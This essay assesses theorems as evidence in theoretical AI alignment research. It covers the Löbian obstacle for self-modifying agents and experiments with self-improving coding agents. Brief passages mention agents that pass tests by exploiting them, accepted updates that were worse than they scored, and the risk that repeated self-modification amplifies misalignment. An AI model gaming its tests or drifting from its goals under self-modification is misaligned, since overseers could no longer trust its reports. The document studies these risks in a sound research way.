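# Theorems as evidence of progress in theoretical alignment research

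## What a funder has to judge in a theorem

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Theoretical alignment research works on this problem by stating definitions and assumptions and proving theorems from them. For example, a theorem might give conditions under which an agent that pursues a goal will let people switch it off, or under which a judge can get true answers by listening to two debaters far more capable than the judge. One branch, agent foundations, studies the mathematical principles of reasoning and decision-making in idealised agents. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did a large share of the early theoretical work.

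Theory is a small part of alignment research. Most alignment researchers train or probe existing models and measure what happens. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey, lists 10 outputs for agent foundations, a theoretical area, and 44 for sparse coding, a single technique for interpreting the inside of a neural network.

Theorists often have no experiment to report because the systems they worry about do not exist yet. The alignment team at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants theory partly because evidence from current models alone "may be too weak". The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, says that testing can find failures but cannot establish that an important class of failures is absent. Some theorems concern agents with unlimited computing power, which nobody can build or test.

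The largest funder of this work is the foundation Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy when it reviewed MIRI's results in 2016. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), its AI safety commitments for the year are on track to pass $1 billion, and its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new nonprofit that combines alignment theory with experiments. Governments also fund this work. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that its Alignment Project has £27 million, including money from partners, and chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications. AI companies contribute to that project too, including OpenAI, whose *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a $7.5 million grant. For smaller grants, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists the Long-Term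 Future Fund, which gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000.

In an established science, these funders could rely on the discipline's judgement. They largely lacked that help with MIRI's programme, which its supporters called highly reliable agent design. Rice and Manheim (2022) observed in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* that the programme drew on philosophy, mathematics and computer science, and that none of the disciplines involved had fully evaluated it.

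### The parts of a theorem

Many alignment theorems describe an AI system as an agent in a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s), which gives the numerical reward the agent receives in each state it visits. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward. If the process never ends, theorists usually multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1, so that the total stays finite.

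Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has ten minutes of battery. It earns a reward of 1 per minute on the bare floor, 3 on the rug, and 0 under the sofa. From the floor, it can either stay or head for the rug. If it heads for the rug, half the time it gets there and stays for good, and half the time it ends up permanently stuck under the sofa. Staying on the floor earns 10. The optimal policy is to head for the rug at once, which earns 30 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of 15.

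A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome, and the agent prefers whichever outcome, or gamble over outcomes, has the higher expected number. Suppose the cleaner's owner assigns 10 to a spotless flat, 6 to a half-clean one and 0 to the cleaner ending up under the sofa. If heading for the rug is equally likely to lead to a spotless flat or to the sofa, that gamble has an expected utility of 5, so the owner prefers a guaranteed half-clean flat. The best action under the reward function someone wrote for the cleaner differs from the best action under the owner's utility function.

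Let f be the reward on the floor and r the reward on the rug. The theorem is that if r is greater than 2f, every optimal policy goes straight to the rug. The proof is that a minute on the floor earns f and a minute after leaving it earns r/2 on average, so every minute of delay loses r/2 − f.

The definitions in this theorem fix what "state", "policy" and "optimal" mean. Its assumptions are that r exceeds 2f, that the cleaner reaches the rug exactly half the time, and that it can never leave the rug or the sofa once there. The conclusion is the clause about making for the rug. The proof establishes only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. If a real cleaner reaches the rug only one time in four, the proof is still sound but the conclusion is bad advice, because with the rewards above, the gamble earns 7.5 on average and staying put earns 10. The proof also doesn't establish that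 a real cleaner follows an optimal policy. One that learned by trial and error may follow a mediocre policy. Perfect optimisation is an idealised assumption, a condition that real systems meet only roughly or not at all.

Definitions need the same scrutiny. If "clean" means that the dust sensor reads zero, then a proof that the machine leaves the flat clean also applies to a machine with tape over its sensor. Resolution's founders suspect that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* expresses the hope that some well-chosen concept will do for AI security what entropy did for information theory.

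The theorems in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) assume, among other things, "gradient flow" (training moves in infinitely small steps), a "two-completion simplex" (the model has only two possible answers to choose between) and a "mean-field approximation" (averages stand in for many interacting parts). In a checklist at the end, the paper states that every theorem comes with its full assumptions and a complete and correct proof. A reader who accepts this may still not know whether a language model with an enormous number of possible answers, trained in finite steps, behaves as the theorems describe.

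### Correctness, surprise, relevance and consequences

A funder can judge four separate things about a theorem. Correctness is whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Expert readers can check this, and so can a proof assistant, software that verifies every step of a formal proof. Surprise is how unlikely informed people thought the result was before anyone proved it. This is hard to measure in hindsight because a result tends to look obvious once published, so the best evidence is a prediction someone wrote down beforehand.

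A theorem's relevance depends on which assumption is essential to the result and how well that assumption fits real systems. The argument for that fit, called the relevance argument, is never part of the proof. A theorem's consequences are what other people did differently because of it, such as changing a design or dropping a plan.

A result can do well on any one of these and badly on the rest. Four invented papers about vacuum cleaners with a stop button illustrate this.

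- Paper A defines an "obedient" cleaner as one that stops when someone presses the button, and proves that obedient cleaners stop when someone presses the button. The proof is correct. It surprises nobody, its definition assumes away the whole difficulty of building such a machine, and no manufacturer changes anything.
- Paper B announces that a cleaner with unlimited computing power would always press its own button. Specialists would have bet heavily against this, and they would have won, because the proof contains a sign error. No real cleaner has unlimited computing power, and nobody acts on the paper.
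- Paper C models an actual product, with its real sensors and braking delay, and concludes that it stops within two seconds. Every engineer expected as much, the proof overlooks the case of a low battery, and the manufacturer carries on as before.
- Paper D assumes that every room is an endless empty plane. Through faulty algebra it reaches a conclusion that everyone already held, that heavier cleaners take longer to stop. A manufacturer reads it and fits stronger brakes.

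Relevance is usually the hardest of the four to judge, partly because an idealised assumption does not always count against a theorem. A guarantee that a system is safe given unlimited computing power may not hold on a real computer. But an impossibility theorem, which proves that no system can meet a given list of conditions together, still applies to real computers if it covers systems with unlimited computing power. Nayebi (2025), speaking at a UK AISI conference, saw hardly any theoretical guarantees in alignment except under strong assumptions, and proposed looking for barriers in best-case settings for this reason. The reasoning holds only where the idealisation makes the task easier. An impossibility theorem about perfect optimisers may not apply to a system that optimises imperfectly.

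The number of steps needed to connect a theorem to a machine also matters. Rice and Manheim count each "leaky" abstraction, meaning a simplification that may leave out something important, as one more assumption in the case for a piece of research. If an argument for a theorem's relevance has five independent steps, each with an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold is about a third.

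### How far a theorem should move a funder

Funders usually commit money before the theorems they hope for exist. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on hiring and on computing needs. Neither part waits for a proof. For a funder in this position, the theorems a group has already proved are evidence about its agenda, the line of research it plans to pursue. The standard rule for weighing such evidence is Bayes' rule, here in its odds form:

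posterior odds that the agenda is fruitful = prior odds × P(theorem | fruitful) / P(theorem | not fruitful)

The prior odds are the funder's odds that the agenda is fruitful before seeing the theorem. The fraction is the probability of seeing the theorem if the agenda is fruitful, divided by the probability of seeing it if the agenda is not.

Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 10% chance of being fruitful, or odds of 1 to 9. The funder thinks a fruitful agenda would have produced a theorem like this one by now with probability 0.6, and an unfruitful one with probability 0.3. The theorem is twice as likely if the agenda is fruitful, so it doubles the odds to 2 to 9 and raises the probability to 2/11, or about 18%. If no such theorem had appeared by now, the odds would be multiplied by 0.4/0.7 and the probability would fall to about 6%.

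If both kinds of agenda would produce the theorem equally often, the fraction is 1 and the funder should stay at 10%, however elegant the proof is. This case is plausible because good mathematicians can prove things about almost any well-posed set of definitions, and machine-written proofs may make it more common.

A surprising theorem is evidence about an agenda only if its probability depends on whether the agenda is fruitful. If it had a 2% chance either way, the funder's estimate should not change. A theorem with a 2% chance if the agenda is fruitful and a 0.2% chance if it is not multiplies the odds of fruitfulness by ten, which raises an initial estimate of 10% to about 53%. Three independent theorems that each double the odds would raise 10% to about 47%, but three theorems that all apply one trick are closer to a single piece of evidence.

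A funder using the formula also has to decide what "fruitful" means. Rice and Manheim distinguish four claims that people have made for highly reliable agent design. The weakest is that the work has some incidental use for safety. A stronger claim, which MIRI calls deconfusion, is that alignment is hopeless until researchers become less confused about what agents and minds are. The other two are that the work will lead to a theory precise enough to build a safe agent from the ground up or, most ambitiously, to predict how an arbitrary agent will behave. The same theorem may be fair evidence of incidental use but almost no evidence that the work will lead to a theory of every possible agent.

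### Two attitudes to idealised models

Much of the disagreement over prior odds comes from differing attitudes to idealisation. Its defenders can point to sciences that began with simplified problems and matured, and RESI cites cryptography. For a long time, designers made ciphers ad hoc and patched them when attackers broke them. The modern field began when researchers defined security exactly and invented schemes that met those definitions under explicit mathematical assumptions. Those inventions have withstood decades of attack. RESI's founders include Shafi Goldwasser, who co-invented one of them, the zero-knowledge proof, so they know this history at first hand and have a stake in the comparison.

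MIRI chose its problems in a similar way, by asking what it would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler", for instance with vast computing power and very simple goals. Computer chess is a precedent. *Unbounded analysis* recounts that Claude Shannon's 1950 paper, the first on the subject, began with a perfect player that searches every legal continuation, which no real machine could do, before turning to practical, imperfect players.

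Cryptographers had the advantage that anyone could test the assumptions behind a proof by attacking the published scheme. Alignment theorists cannot yet attack a superintelligent system to see whether a theorem's assumptions fit it.

Sceptics can point to a theorem in quantum physics about hidden variables, which the mathematician John von Neumann published in 1932. Hidden variables are unobserved quantities that would fix the result of each measurement where quantum mechanics gives only probabilities. On the standard account, the theorem persuaded physicists that such quantities are impossible. *Grete Hermann* (2008) identifies the assumption on which the proof relied, that the average value of a sum of two quantities equals the sum of their average values. Quantum mechanics obeys this rule for averages, but the hidden values of a single particle need not. In suitable units, a particle's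 spin measures +1 or −1 along each of two perpendicular axes, but the quantity that quantum mechanics defines as the sum of these two spin components measures +√2 or −√2. Two values that are each +1 or −1 cannot add up to either result. Mermin (2018), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, makes the general point that a hidden-variable theory can break one of von Neumann's assumptions and leave the rest of quantum mechanics intact.

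The philosopher Grete Hermann published this objection in 1935 and the physicist John Bell published his in 1966, and people continued to cite the theorem widely in between. Scholars still dispute how much von Neumann was to blame. *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof* (Dieks, 2018) argues that he never claimed to rule out hidden variables altogether, only to show that theories containing them must differ in structure from quantum mechanics. *Homer nodded* (Mermin and Schack, 2018) rejects that reading and sides with Hermann and Bell. On either view, the theorem's assumption is too weak to support the claim that hidden variables are impossible.

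Resolution's launch announcement says a proof is worth "a thousand experiments", but the founders expect their own theories and proofs to be "toy", with hypotheses that real training may not strictly meet. They conclude that even after a formal proof, an additional empirical test could raise their confidence.

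## The Löbian obstacle: can an agent trust its own proofs?

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about what a formal system can prove about its own proofs. In 2013 two researchers working with MIRI argued that the theorem creates a serious difficulty for any AI system that redesigns itself and requires proof that each new version is safe. This difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, became a main theme of MIRI's early work. Logicians accept Löb's theorem without reservation, and the debate over the obstacle is almost entirely about its relevance to AI alignment.

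### Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules for deriving statements from them. The theorem covers systems that include ordinary arithmetic, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel had shown how to encode formulas and proofs as numbers, so statements of arithmetic can also be about proofs. Write □P for the arithmetical statement that the system proves P. Löb's theorem is then:

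If the system proves □P → P, it proves P.

The formula □P → P means "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, a reliable system proves this formula only for statements P that it also proves, though one might expect it to do so for every P.

The argument needs three facts about □. If the system proves A, it proves □A. It proves that □B follows from □(A → B) and □A. And it proves □A → □□A. Gödel's methods supply a self-referring sentence S, which the system proves equivalent to □S → P, so S means "if this sentence is provable, then P". Now suppose the system proves □P → P.

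1. If S is provable, then so is □S → P, because the two are equivalent. In that case □S is provable as well, and therefore P is. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □S → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P, it proves □S → P.
3. But □S → P is equivalent to S, so it proves S.
4. Since it proves S, it proves □S. With step 2, it proves P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that the system never proves 0 = 1, or in other words that it is consistent. So a system that proves its own consistency also proves 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

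### From the theorem to an obstacle

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013) applied Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called an agent "tiling" if it will approve building agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward formalisation of such an agent has problems with self-reference.

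MIRI wanted proof because it did not think testing was enough. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) cite an experiment in which a genetic algorithm, which evolves designs by trial and error, had to make an oscillator. It used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. They argue that a system smarter than people could find far stranger solutions, so its designers need a formal understanding of why it should behave well outside the test environment.

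A later MIRI paper gives the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself.

1. Version 1 takes an action only if it has a proof, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. "Safe" means that nothing that follows from the action overwrites the file.
2. Version 1 considers installing version 2, which follows the same rule and also uses T.
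3. Version 1 cannot check version 2's future actions one by one, because version 2 may be more capable and will meet situations that version 1 cannot foresee. All it can establish is that T will prove each of those actions safe.
4. To conclude that the actions really are safe, version 1 must prove in T that, for every action a, if T proves a safe, then a is safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that every action is safe, including overwriting the file.

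If T is reliable, version 1 therefore cannot complete step 4, so it refuses the update. It refuses even if version 2 differs only in the colour of its menus, because version 2 would still act on proofs in T.

Version 1 can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus axioms to the effect that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same kind of axioms about T₁. Suppose version 1 uses T₂, version 2 uses T₁ and version 3 uses T₀.

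- Version 1 can approve version 2. Version 2 does only what T₁ proves safe, and T₂ has axioms by which those proofs are true.
- Version 2 can approve version 3 in the same way, because T₁ has axioms by which T₀'s proofs are true.
- Version 3 has no such axioms. It can still take ordinary actions that it proves safe one at a time, but it cannot approve a version 4 that acts on proofs in T₀.

Each replacement uses up one level. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would allow a thousand replacements instead of two, but each version would still prove less than the one before. For instance, T₁ proves that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ itself does not prove.

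### Ways round it

One remedy is for the operating system to require that every new version keep the same proof checker and replacement mechanism. Engineers would then have to establish only once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that what it proves is true. Milawa, a theorem prover, is less restrictive. It lets users replace its whole proof checker if they prove that the new checker accepts only statements that the old one could have proved. Neither remedy lets the system adopt a more powerful way of reasoning.

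Benja Fallenstein of MIRI proposed a more ambitious remedy, parametric polymorphism, which replaces the fixed level with a variable. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implemented a version of it called model polymorphism. HOL stands for higher-order logic, but here it refers to a popular family of proof assistants, according to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015). Ramana Kumar and others had already defined HOL's proofs inside HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar call this formalised copy "inner HOL" and the system used to reason about it "outer HOL".

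To trust inner HOL, outer HOL needs an extra assumption, for which the paper uses strongly inaccessible cardinals. A cardinal is the size of a set. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is an uncountable size that is larger than the number of subsets of any smaller set, and that can't be reached by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. The usual axioms of set theory do not prove that one exists, so using one requires assuming that it does. A set that large is large enough to contain a model of HOL, a collection of objects that makes all of HOL's axioms true.

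The trust argument has two parts. Kumar and his collaborators had already proved that every statement provable in inner HOL is true in every model. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote software that builds one particular model and proves that a given statement is true in that model exactly when it is true outside the model. So if inner HOL proves P, then P is true.

The software can produce this implication even for a false P. If outer and inner HOL had the same axioms, Löb's theorem would then let outer HOL prove the false P, but only outer HOL assumes the inaccessible cardinal. Repeating the construction shows that a system that assumes n + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals can trust proofs that assume n. With fixed numbers, this gives the same descending sequence as before, in which a system that assumes three can trust one that assumes two, and so on.

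The variable removes the descent. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and any later versions it permits behave safely for t updates. Let C(t) mean that t nested inaccessible cardinals exist (C(0) requires only that the sets in use are large enough for HOL's basic objects). The operating system installs version v only if it has an inner HOL proof that, for every t, C(t) implies Safe(t, v).

1. Engineers first verify the initial system v₀ apart from its replacement mechanism, which gives Safe(0, v₀).
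2. Showing Safe(t + 1, v₀) then comes down to showing Safe(t, v) for every version v that v₀ could install.
3. Each such v comes with a proof that C(t) implies Safe(t, v). One additional cardinal lets outer HOL trust that proof, so C(t + 1) implies Safe(t, v).
4. Therefore C(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v₀), and in general C(t) implies Safe(t, v₀) for every t.

The result for v₀ has the same form as the result v₀ requires for its successors. Each update needs one more cardinal but leaves one fewer update to cover, and the two changes cancel, so version 5 can hold version 6 to the same standard that version 1 applied to version 2. To conclude that the initial system is safe for any number of updates, one must still assume C(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a stronger assumption, the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, is enough for this, and that assuming it is not uncommon in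 set theory.

There is little doubt that the result is correct, since the proof assistant HOL4 checks the theorems that the software produces. An external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) called the underlying idea, that a system needs some layering to check its own kind of proofs, "folklore", and noted that Bruno Barras had already used inaccessible cardinals this way in the proof assistant Coq. The reviewer credited the paper with linking the idea to self-updating software and with building the first working machinery for towers of such reasoning in a general-purpose logic.

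The same reviewer noticed that the paper lacked a case study of an actual self-updating program and didn't seem to include a proof checker that can run inside HOL, which such a program would need. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, agreed in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He added that Kumar was leading a follow-on project but that unpolished parts of HOL had slowed it.

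### Does the obstacle bind real systems?

The argument from Löb's theorem to AI safety assumes that agents act only on what they can prove. No one in the dispute expected real AI systems to work that way. The disagreement was about whether the problem remains when the assumption fails.

One of Open Philanthropy's internal reviewers thought that reflection, meaning reasoning about one's own reasoning, was probably not a problem for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kinds of evidence people use, but saw "room for legitimate disagreement". A second internal reviewer expected AI systems to be heuristic reasoners, which use logic where it helps but do not depend on proving theorems. This reviewer suggested that even for an AI built around theorem proving, designers could add enough levels of trust for any finite number of successors.

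The first reviewer endorsed an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the tiling-agents draft at a MIRI workshop in November 2012. In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, Christiano imagines an agent A that shares our values and estimates things as well as we do. When A considers building an agent B, it has to estimate how good a world with B in it would be, which is an empirical question like any other. If A's estimates have no predictable bias, A will weigh B correctly without any axiom that B's beliefs are true. To the extent that people trust themselves in this way, they do so because they have seen how often they turn out to be right.

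Self-reference causes few problems for an agent of this kind. Christiano gives the example of the sentence "I assign this sentence less than 50% probability". An agent that notices it has assigned the sentence 49% can conclude that the sentence is true and revise its belief. In a logical system, such a belief would be a theorem, which the system cannot retract.

A defender of proof can answer that ordinary confidence is too weak for a long series of changes. If each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the agent's goals, a billion changes will almost certainly corrupt them. Christiano thinks the relevant number of changes is closer to ten. Ten changes that each improve efficiency by 30% make the system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then it is so much better at design that earlier work on the problem is obsolete. If each of the ten changes carries a 1%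 risk, the chance of getting through all of them safely is about 90%. The risk per change therefore still matters, but testing could plausibly reduce it. Christiano adds that old versions of the system can watch new ones operate.

He also thinks that people can leave the problem to AI systems with human-level reasoning, which would be as good as people at judging whether a design is reliable. This conflicts with MIRI's reason for choosing its problems. Soares and Fallenstein chose topics they thought people could not safely delegate to machines, and they warned against delegating a crucial task before understanding exactly what the task is. The disagreement depends on whether the first human-level systems will be trustworthy, and Christiano's argument assumes an agent that already shares our values.

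Soares conceded to the reviewers that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that principled probabilistic reasoning would probably avoid analogous problems. But he argued that if a heuristic approximates a method that would not work, the heuristic probably won't work very well either. He considered logic the best existing tool for representing claims such as "this program outputs 7", and so the simplest setting in which to study how an agent with limited powers of deduction could reason about itself. He also rejected the suggestion of using a large but finite number of levels, because nobody at MIRI was planning to run such agents. MIRI saw the failure of self-trust as a symptom and hoped to learn from it what existing models of reasoning were missing.

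The argument about approximation works only if real heuristics approximate proof. A heuristic that estimates reliability from a track record approximates statistical inference, which Löb's theorem doesn't rule out. Soares's other defence, that logic is a convenient toy setting, is harder to refute, but it makes the obstacle much weaker evidence of a danger in real systems. By his own account, he disagreed with the reviewers mainly about how hard it is to align a very capable system without a principled understanding of it, and about how far basic research can influence which kind of AI comes first. No theorem in this area settles either question.

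### Self-trust without proofs: the theory

MIRI-style researchers have since tried to prove that probabilistic agents can trust themselves. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, and credit the point to a 2013 post by Stuart Armstrong. In their framework, an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that later self when it has the chance. A design tiles if the agent's earlier selves trust its later ones.

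They study agents that follow updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. If the agent chooses its whole policy in a single calculation, a proof of a few lines shows that no self-modification can be strictly better than leaving itself unchanged. The proof assumes that the world rewards only what the agent does, so rewriting oneself to behave in a certain way is worth exactly as much as behaving that way. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust a decision it has not yet made.

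Their main theorem lets the agent choose one action at a time without knowing its later choices, but it needs five assumptions. One is that each self-modification can change only the response to a single observation, a restriction they call "obviously severe". Another is that the agent does not underestimate the value of a later choice, even though it does not know which action it will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Without this assumption, the agent might underrate its later judgement and prefer to fix its action in advance.

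This outcome supports the reviewers on the narrow point, since the new proofs don't use Löb's theorem. It also gives some support to Soares, because an agent with limited computing power still has to estimate the quality of decisions it cannot yet calculate. The new theorem assumes the agent has a good estimate, but a theory would have to explain how it gets one. Demski and colleagues hope to fill this gap with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, but they present their results as sketches and call even the version they hope for "woefully unrealistic". Christiano's agent needs only unbiased estimates, but his essay doesn't explain how it would get them either.

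### Self-improvement by testing

Self-improving programs now exist, and many of their designers use tests instead of proofs. Their proof-based predecessor is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It searches for proofs about its own code and, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), rewrites itself only after proving that switching now has higher utility than continuing to search for something better.

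Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own code and then takes a coding test. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of agents, usually one that scores well and has few offspring. The parent examines its own test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model the search had not used, the original agent solved 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

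Agents did not have to improve on their parents to stay in the archive. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, but their descendants went on to beat all their predecessors. A rule requiring proof of improvement at every step would have excluded those two agents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows that a program can improve itself without proving anything about its successors. It is poor evidence about Löb's theorem, though, because Zhang and colleagues give a different reason for abandoning proof. Whether a change helps depends on how the underlying language model responds to it, and nobody can derive that from axioms, even by assuming an inaccessible cardinal. A new testing tool, for example, might help one agent and confuse another.

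The experiment also provides little evidence about whether safety survives self-modification, which was MIRI's concern, because it measured coding ability. Zhang and colleagues reported no sign of harmful behaviour, but they ran the agents in isolated environments and warned that if a benchmark omits properties such as safety, repeated self-modification could amplify misalignment. The language model inside the agent stayed frozen, and the agent could not alter the procedure that selected parents and maintained the archive. In this respect the design resembles the operating system with an unchangeable replacement mechanism, where the Löbian obstacle does not arise.

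Researchers have since tried to make the tests more trustworthy. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes as a successor, guides its search by how promising an agent's whole line of descendants is. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) accept a change only with a statistical certificate of improvement, and they spread a limited total risk of error over the whole run.

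Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) found in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* that when agents accepted any update with a higher test score, an average of 45.59% of the accepted updates were in fact inferior. With their method, TRUST, the figure was 2.78%, and the average final gain was 24.84 percentage points, the highest of the methods they compared.

TRUST compares the old and new agents on one task after another and keeps a running score of the evidence for the new one. If the update is unacceptable, the expected value of that score is at most 1, so its chance of ever reaching 100 is at most 1%. Suppose the designers allow an error rate of 10% over ten rounds and divide it evenly. The first update then needs a score of 100. If it passes, the next needs only 50. The limit applies to the proportion of accepted updates that are bad, so accepting one update allows a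 higher risk of error on the next.

Gao and colleagues prove that the expected proportion of unacceptable updates stays within the limit. The proof depends on the assumption that reusing the same test tasks inflates the scores of bad updates by no more than a correction the designers choose. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) raises a related difficulty. A better score on held-out data is not enough if the range of possible successors keeps growing relative to the data, because with enough candidates some will do well by luck. Even with a perfect correction, "unacceptable" in TRUST means scoring too low on the chosen kind of task, so an oscillator that works by picking up a neighbour's signal would pass.

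All these guarantees also need a fixed standard for judging changes. TRUST updates the agent's prompts, tools and workflow but not its own acceptance rule. Theorists who still require proofs also keep the standard fixed. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* extends the Gödel machine's optimality guarantee to a new framework in which the axioms and the utility function are read-only. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the recent systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make even the self-modification procedure editable. A coding score is weak evidence that a new rule for accepting changes is sound. Testing such a rule directly would require running it long enough to see which bad updates it accepts, and using a separate standard to identify them.

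## How Open Philanthropy graded MIRI's results in 2016

Open Philanthropy assessed five MIRI results in 2016, including Fallenstein and Kumar's HOL paper, before deciding how much to give the institute. It explained the grant at length because it and other donors had found MIRI's work hard to judge. It also released nine anonymised reviews. Soares had written down beforehand how he expected the reviewers to react, so the episode can serve as an experiment in grading theorems.

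### Who graded what

MIRI picked the results from its previous 18 months of work. Apart from the HOL paper, they all concerned logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about statements whose truth follows from what a reasoner already knows but would take too long to work out. One reviewer gave the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π. In standard probability theory, the statement that this digit is 7 has a probability of either 0 or 1, since only calculation is needed to settle it. A reasoner who cannot do the calculation would more sensibly say about 1/10, and would want the probabilities of the ten possible digits to add up to 1. The other four results were:

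- *Inductive Coherence*, which defines a standard for probabilities that improve as a computer keeps running and that respect logical relations between statements. It also gives an algorithm that meets the standard.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, about predicting the results of computations when the answers arrive later and later.
- *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy.
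- Logical induction, a result so new that MIRI had not written it up. MIRI presented it in person to Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's programme on AI risk, and to Paul Christiano.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to favour newer staff when selecting papers, because it wanted to know what an additional hire might contribute, and to avoid older work that Christiano, one of its own judges, might have helped with. MIRI also sent a game theory paper, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. In the discussion of a fundraising appeal that autumn, MIRI staff said that the paper was the only submission written with academic readers in mind and that Open Philanthropy had left it out.

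Two groups judged the work. Open Philanthropy says the outside group consisted of seven computer science professors and one graduate student, but its counts of reviewers for each paper add up to seven. They assessed the quality of the argument, the novelty and difficulty of the results, and their significance for the theory of reasoning with limited powers of deduction. Open Philanthropy asked only the second group about AI risk. This group consisted of four technical advisers: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of them read each written paper and judged how far it advanced MIRI's agenda, regardless of the agenda's merit, and then how much more work of this kind would help with AI risk.

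Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. At the end, he met for a day with the advisers and his colleagues Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky to compare impressions.

Open Philanthropy's form for outside reviewers included the question "How hard would it be for someone else to derive results like these?" and suggested answering in people and time. The scale ran from progress a graduate student could match in about a month to progress only a few people in the field could match in six months. This measures difficulty, but the form had no question about surprise, meaning how likely a result had seemed beforehand. A result that nobody expected may still be easy to prove once someone thinks of stating it.

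### The verdicts

The HOL paper's outside reviewer estimated that "about 20 people in the world today" had the background to begin such a project immediately, because it takes both deep knowledge of logic and unusual programming skill. The programming would probably take them well under a year, but planning the design would be unpredictable.

The reviewers of *Asymptotic Convergence* gave much lower estimates. One thought a junior professor or postdoctoral researcher could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, but would need another month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive them in "a day or two". Neither outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* gave an estimate.

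*Asymptotic Convergence* studies a learner that receives forecasts from many "experts" and tries to do as well as the best of them. If the outcome of forecast n arrives only after eⁿ steps, the learner has seen only about log T outcomes by step T, too few to tell which expert to follow. The paper therefore assumes that one expert makes the best possible forecasts from the available information, and proves that the learner's performance eventually approaches that expert's. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers objected that this amounts to assuming that whatever predicts short computations well also predicts long ones well, which was the hard part of the problem.

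The paper's correctness was also in doubt, because one outside reviewer could not confirm the main proof. Part of the proof used an upper bound on the probability that a running score ever reaches a threshold M. The bound holds when M is a fixed number, but the proof applied it to an M that depended on chance. The bound can fail in that case, for example when M is whatever total the score happens to reach, because the score then always reaches M. The reviewer suspected that considerable effort would repair the proof. Soares agreed that the proof was lax, and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications.

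The reviewers mainly objected to the definition in *Inductive Coherence*. Part of it concerns sequences of statements in which each implies the next, and one outside reviewer saw no reason why a real decision-maker's probabilities should behave well on them. An adviser added that a system could meet the definition and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. The algorithm's running time is also doubly exponential. If it takes 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, n = 10 requires more than 10³⁰⁸ steps. Soares replied that nobody meant the algorithm to be practical, and that even a very slow method was progress because existing theories of ideal reasoning describe methods that no computer can carry out at all.

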